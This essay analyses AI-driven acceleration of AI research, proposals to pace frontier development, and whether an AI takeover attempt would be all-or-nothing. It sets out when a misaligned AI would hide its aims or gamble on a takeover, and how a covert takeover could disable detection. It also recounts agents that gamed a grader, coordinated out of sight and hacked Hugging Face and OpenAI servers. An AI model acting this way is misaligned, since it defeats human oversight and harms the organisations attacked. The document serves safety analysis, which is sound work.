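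Ord also shows that even when feedback is immediate, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. One example is dA/dt = A × log(A). If A starts at 2, it reaches about 3 × 10¹⁶ at time 4 but is finite at every later time. The log(A) factor could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of others grew. Only a narrow range of continuous equations behaves this way, but if each pass through the feedback loop takes some minimum time, all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite at every time.

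A falling doubling time can make an asymptote seem near to anyone who follows only that measure, even when the generation time is constant. Ord defines the doubling time as the generation time divided by the number of doublings in one generation. In the example with squares, the doubling time falls from six months in the first generation to about one month in the fourth and half a month in the fifth, while the generation time stays at six months.

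Generation time determines how often the people in charge can examine a new AI before it helps build the next one, and the number of doublings per generation determines how different the next one will be. One doubling took over a thousand generations in Fermi's pile, but a single generation in AI development could bring several doublings. People might therefore have plenty of time between generations but few chances to learn from small steps.

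Long training runs slow the feedback much as delayed neutrons slowed the reactor. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software, without waiting for new chip factories. In Ord's list of feedback loops, designing the next generation of chip-printing machines takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and improving the software tools around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of gains quickly if the model itself stays the same.

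On these assumptions, Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through four stages. It would first be exponential at a human pace. It would then accelerate as AI shortens the loop, and become exponential again at a much faster pace once the loop can get no shorter. Finally, it would level off at some limit of hardware, data, algorithms or intelligence itself. Progress could still be worryingly fast without an asymptote, because research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into each year even if the curve kept its shape.

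### How strong the feedback might be

Many estimates of r start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows.

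Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and A measures how efficiently the software uses them. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The equation then takes the earlier form, with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 if β is 0.4 and 0.8 if β is 0.8.

The two can be compared using past growth rates. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of their software have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the workforce. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this kind of test and finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. In its model, the feedback would then overcome the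 growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The rate of improvement is quite uncertain. Forethought, a research organisation, cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running them fell faster, halving about every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimates that training and running efficiency both double about every six months.

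For illustration, suppose that research effort doubled every year and λ is 0.6. If efficiency doubled every six months, β is 0.3 and r is 1.3. If it doubled every 14 months, the upper end of the interval, β is 0.7 and r is 0.9.

Efficiency has also improved at very different rates across fields. Training efficiency doubled every 25 days for one video game and every 16 months for image recognition. In a broad survey of algorithms, nearly half of the families hardly improved over several decades. The recent pace for language models may not continue.

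The main dispute is over computing power for experiments. If past progress depended on more chips as well as more people, a test that counts only people overstates what extra AI researchers could do with a fixed number of chips. For example, if labour and computing power contribute equally to research, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4 give an r of 0.9 instead of 1.2. Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them.

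Training time is the other bottleneck. Forethought argues that more efficient training would shorten each generation, so progress could keep accelerating. Ord agrees that this could work for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum. The two positions are compatible, because a minimum would prevent progress from becoming infinite in a finite time but would still allow dramatic progress within months.

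Later economic work by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also models an AI that does research as well as a person and improves its own efficiency. Ord objects that this kind of growth is an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. His objection understates the danger in one respect, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But abundant, cheap AI labour might achieve little in fields where answers can't be checked automatically, because much recent training relies on such checks.

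A short run of data can't show whether A will reach a vertical asymptote. If monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% kept rising in that way, A would follow e^(0.05t²) and never reach one, even though those first rates look like the start of an explosion. The result depends on how the feedback changes over the whole period ahead, and near the threshold even small errors in measuring it change the forecast completely.

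### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

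| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

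Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Most tasks in the benchmarks also have clear answers, which may make them easier to speed up than open-ended work.

The pace of AI research could double without passing a threshold like the reactor's. Suppose people produce improvements at the old rate, and each improvement leads to f others through AI. The total pace settles at 1/(1 − f) times the old one, so an f of 0.5 doubles it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an f between about 0.23 and 0.67, well below the threshold of one. This calculation assumes that f is constant and that the pace has already settled, and both assumptions may be false. If better models are raising f,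 the pace will keep increasing, most sharply as f approaches one. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 would multiply the pace by five.

Forecasts therefore depend on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica reports the same finding but limits it to the next year.

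A simple example shows how much the answer depends on generation time. Suppose research starts at twice its old pace and doubles in speed each time it makes as much progress as used to take two years. The first such step takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and the infinite series ends after two years. If no step can take less than a month, the pace levels off at two years' worth of progress a month, which would still be extremely fast, at 24 times the old pace.

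AI agents can already do some of the work of AI research, but their success varies by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

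These percentages don't translate directly into faster progress. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and someone has to check the results for errors. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if coding took half of researchers' time and the other work is a strict bottleneck, output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. Automating 90% of the work would raise the limit to tenfold, and automating 99% would raise it to a hundredfold, so most of the acceleration could come from automating the last few tasks. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling assumptions.

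Whether AI progress counts as exponential can also depend on the unit of measurement. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, which is exponential growth. Ord shows that the test for an asymptote gives the same answer whether one uses a measure or its logarithm, but some measures can become infinite without infinite ability. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, would become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task it covers.

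### Pacing as the response

The final-size equation has no counterpart for AI that improves AI, because capability has no pool of hosts. In a computer outbreak, defenders can at least estimate how many machines are vulnerable, but nobody can measure how much room AI has left to improve.

Owners can clean a machine infected by a worm and fix its flaw, but pausing AI development does not undo the progress already made. On the other hand, the people who would have to respond own the computers where the growth takes place, so they do not have to find hidden copies as they would with a worm. Their difficulty is deciding to slow down and getting competitors to do the same, since a developer that pauses alone may only fall behind.

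Premise 3 therefore depends on whether AI progresses faster than developers and governments can understand each new system and agree on what to do. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment, thought in early November that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

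People may recognize these changes only after they happen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Ord lists several possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may increase per month, compulsory pauses at set levels and bans on certain kinds of self-improvement. A compulsory review between generations would directly lengthen generation time. In the example where every two years' worth of progress doubles the pace, a three-month minimum per step would cap research at eight times the old speed, while a one-month minimum would cap it at 24 times. These caps hold only if the gain per step stays the same. Developers could use a longer interval to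 prepare a larger jump, so a rule about timing would also need a rule about the size of each step.

Ord also suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times. Forethought warns that rules based on computing power would quickly become outdated if most progress came from software. It recommends monitoring research inside companies and evaluating the most powerful systems they use internally.

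OpenAI has discussed slowing down while trying to automate more of its research. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped for a slowdown.

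On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would rise over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score means better predictions.

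Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The objection is serious because a company could stay within the limit while the abilities that speed up AI research kept growing. A pacing agreement needs a measure of those abilities, but METR's estimates for a single company range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis.

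## Whether an AI takeover attempt would be all or nothing

A pacing agreement helps only if people can recognise a dangerous AI while they can still respond. Some writers doubt this, because a capable AI with hostile aims would behave well until it was able to win. On this view, a takeover attempt, in which AI systems try to put themselves permanently beyond human control, would either succeed completely or never begin. People draw the same conclusion about fast replicators, but here the reason is that the AI chooses when to act, regardless of how fast anything spreads.

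### Waiting until it can win

"Superintelligences don't give warning shots," Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and a warning shot is a failure that does limited harm and prompts people to act. Spelled out with the help of related posts, the argument has five premises:

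1. The AI has goals that it could pursue better without human control.
2. If it tries to take control and fails, people will shut it down or change it.
3. It can judge its chances accurately and hide its aims in the meantime.
4. Its chances improve while it waits.
5. If it succeeds, people can't regain control.

Therefore the AI makes no attempt until it would succeed, and the first attempt that people see is one they cannot stop.

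Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. In its example, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months. The AI would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to lie low for a year and perhaps pretend to be less able.

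The argument doesn't depend on doubling, since an AI that gained 100 points a year instead would wait six years and then do the same thing. The AI doesn't have to copy itself either. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, companies run hundreds of millions of copies because that is profitable, and the AIs mostly behave, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated, doomed attacks on their government. Measures that lower a replicator's R would therefore not affect this argument. A fast replicator seldom stops partway because people have little time to respond while it spreads, whereas a strategic AI deliberately avoids acting when people could still stop it.

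How sure an AI must be of success before attempting a takeover depends on what it would lose by failing. Let full control be worth 1 to the AI, shutdown 0, and lasting obedience u. The AI does better by attempting a takeover than by obeying if its chance of success is above u. If u is 0.9, the AI acts only when it is more than 90% sure, and at most one in ten such attempts fails. If u is 0.1, because the AI gets almost nothing it wants under human control, any chance above 10% is worth taking, and most attempts could fail.

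An AI with such extreme aims will hold back only if waiting improves its chances enough. Suppose its chance of success is 20% now and would be 60% in a year. Waiting is better only if the AI has more than a one-in-three chance of still running, with the same goals, by then. Developers often replace a model within a year. An AI that expected to be replaced might therefore gamble early, unless it expected its successor to share its goals, in which case it would lose little by waiting.

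### AIs that try too early

Christiano accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that an AI catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup that people have little chance to resist. But he thinks a single failure is very unlikely to lead quickly to doom. He expects slightly weaker AIs to exist before any AI can overpower everyone with some extraordinary technology. Those weaker AIs will either kill people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research, possibly including safety research.

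He also doubts that AIs could hide their abilities for long. Developers constantly train AIs to do impressive work, so training would weed out any that held back. This argument applies much less to hidden aims, because an AI can do excellent work while it waits to act on them.

Christiano's 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world in which AIs run factories, write most code and monitor one another. A single misbehaving AI is generally not a problem there, because others would oppose it or alert people. Each AI gains from a revolt only if the others join, so the AIs may all obey for a long time and then defect together. A war could trigger the revolt, and so could a few early defectors whose actions persuade the rest that people are losing control.

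Such a cascade can also stall. Suppose 10 of 100 AIs defect regardless of what the others do, another 40 join once 10 have defected, and the last 50 would join only once 80 had. The revolt stops at 50. If the last 50 had also been willing to join once 10 had defected, all 100 would have revolted. An all-or-nothing revolt is therefore more likely among AIs that think alike, as copies of one model or AIs with similar training might.

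Errors of judgement can also lead to a takeover attempt. Suppose takeover is hopeless, but each AI has a 2% chance of overrating its prospects badly enough to try. The chance of at least one attempt among 100 AIs is 87% if they err independently, but only 2% if they are identical copies that always judge alike. The first to try will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances, so early attempts are especially likely to fail. A failure also gives people a reason to tighten security, which can spoil the chances of more capable AIs that were waiting.

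Some AIs may not want to take over the world. Christiano's example is an AI that would love to control a computer for 30 seconds to set its own reward. AIs like that would cause small, local failures, which he calls a great source of evidence, but he worries about how developers would use it. If they simply train AIs not to repeat each failure, an AI could learn to behave well, or it could learn that small misbehaviour gets caught and that any misbehaviour has to be big enough to succeed. He does not know which of these an AI would learn, and he puts the probability of outcomes like these in the tens of percent.

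### How long people would have to learn

People can learn from early failures only if they have enough time. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the speed of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expected the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it doubles within one. That would give people several years with powerful but beatable AIs. He put the chance of a faster takeoff at about a third. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says Christiano told them he now considers the slower course only 40% likely.

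Yudkowsky replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it. He argued by analogy to evolution, where the last 10,000 years of human progress are a tiny fraction of the total time. Astral Codex Ten found this less convincing than Christiano's view, because AI tools already help researchers a little and nothing obvious prevents them from helping gradually more. The acceleration of AI research measured since then is consistent with a gradual rise, which could still be quick.

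A long intermediate period would not completely remove the difficulty. People can test safety measures only on AIs that are unable to take over, and the measures then have to work on AIs that are able to. If ten measures were all necessary and each had an independent 95% chance of still working on the more capable AIs, the chance that all ten would work is only about 60%. Christiano agrees that people get only one critical try, but he argues that they can learn beforehand by studying deception and other failures in weaker AIs.

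### Whether people would heed a warning

Much of the hope for intermediate outcomes depends on warning shots. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains their appeal: AI has so far done far less harm than some people predict it will, so many others are waiting for more evidence before they support a halt.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that warning shots may happen but that people are unprepared to use them. A clear disaster would almost have to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, so people might draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping with a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the answer is a smarter AI that is harder to trick. They also cite COVID-19. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected the pandemic to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research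 was continuing with few restrictions.

Their favourable example is the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace a model's misbehaviour to its cause like this, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The comparison is still more a reason to prepare than to despair, because investigators can learn a good deal from what an AI did and wrote.

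### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

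The agents seem to have had a narrow motive. Many had been given an impossible task and were trying to get a passing score anyway. They had already worked out the answers by a shortcut but believed the automatic grader would check how they got them, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

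OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own network and took full control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

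People were slow to understand what was happening. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the staff who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. Their repairs happened to erase the agents' message board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first known message, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

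Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the main model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company called the incident a "warning shot", and its response shows that a failure can lead to costly countermeasures. But the full public account came 38 days after the alert. A four-year intermediate period would leave time for almost forty investigations of that length, while a one-month period would end before the first was finished.

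The outcome was partial. The agents seriously compromised parts of two companies but fell far short of a takeover. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of the agents joined the message board. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Others read the board, judged the attack unethical and left. The attack lost momentum when it did partly by luck, because a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended.

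The agents also did not meet the conditions of the strategic argument. They misjudged their own grader, pursued a small aim and made little effort to hide from people. Investigators examined about 1,300 records and found faked commands in at least 96, but these seemed to be small tests of ways to fool the grader. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden fakes and relied heavily on AI to read the records.

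The incident therefore shows that AIs sometimes do alarming things before they can win, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim otherwise. Their claim is about an AI that can outmanoeuvre everyone and knows it. We would expect weaker agents to make clumsy attacks whether or not such an AI would wait, so the incident is poor evidence either way. The agents also weren't trying to take over the world.

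In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one, because future agents could cover their tracks better. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating AIs were known for six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full takeover. This is an impression of the agents' ambition and cooperation, and nobody has a scale for measuring how close they came. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that damage can't be used as the scale, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

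### Computers, institutions and lives

A "total" takeover could mean one that reaches all computers, all institutions or all human lives, and an AI could succeed at one of these levels but fail at the next.

| Stage | What sets the pace | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Infecting computers | Copying time and the supply of suitable machines | Patches, filters and disconnection |
| Controlling institutions | How quickly people hand over work and authority | Human checks, rival institutions and other AIs |
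| Killing people on a large scale | Access to weapons, or the time to make and deliver them | Military safeguards, distance and medicine |

The first stage, spreading between computers, can take minutes. The Slammer worm spread that quickly but didn't take control of any institution. The second stage, gaining that control, depends largely on human decisions. In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems that might detect it. They then draw newer models into the operation and gain control of the company as it hands more work to AI. Finally, they seize military or political power once governments and armed forces depend on their systems. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months and considered it plausible that the rest could follow.

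An AI would need about a 98% chance of success at each of five such steps to have a 90% chance of completing them all, assuming the steps are independent. That would be hard to achieve with steps that no one has ever attempted. However, the early steps are covert, so the AI could take them one at a time and stop if the next looked too risky. People could also discover the attempt at each step, so partial outcomes are more likely than if everything depended on a single move.

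In Cold Takes' version, the main obstacle for the AIs is being shut down. If people realised what was happening, they could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need property that is safe from shutdown, which they might get by recruiting human allies or by deceiving a company about what its own machines were doing. A modest amount of property might house a very large population of AIs.

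Military control could take longer. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* argues that even if AI advances very quickly, armed forces need far longer to test a breakthrough and build it into their doctrine than engineers need to produce it. This delays any plan that relies on militaries adopting AI, but it offers less protection against an AI that breaks into existing weapons systems.

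People could also lose control of AI long before any extinction. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* predicts that the first self-replicating AIs will be "very dumb" and perhaps stoppable. If later ones could adapt and evade shutdown, it estimates a 60% chance that people would gradually and irreversibly lose control. They would then have to choose between living with the AIs and switching off the internet to remove them, which would eventually starve cities.

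An AI that tried to kill everyone with a disease would again be relying on a replicator, so the limits on an outbreak's final size would apply. With an R0 of 5 and uniform mixing, an outbreak misses about 0.7% of people, or more than 50 million worldwide, even if nobody takes precautions. Killing them too would require further outbreaks or other weapons, and survivors would have time to isolate themselves. An AI that already controlled the world's major institutions would need speed much less, because few people could still organise a defence.
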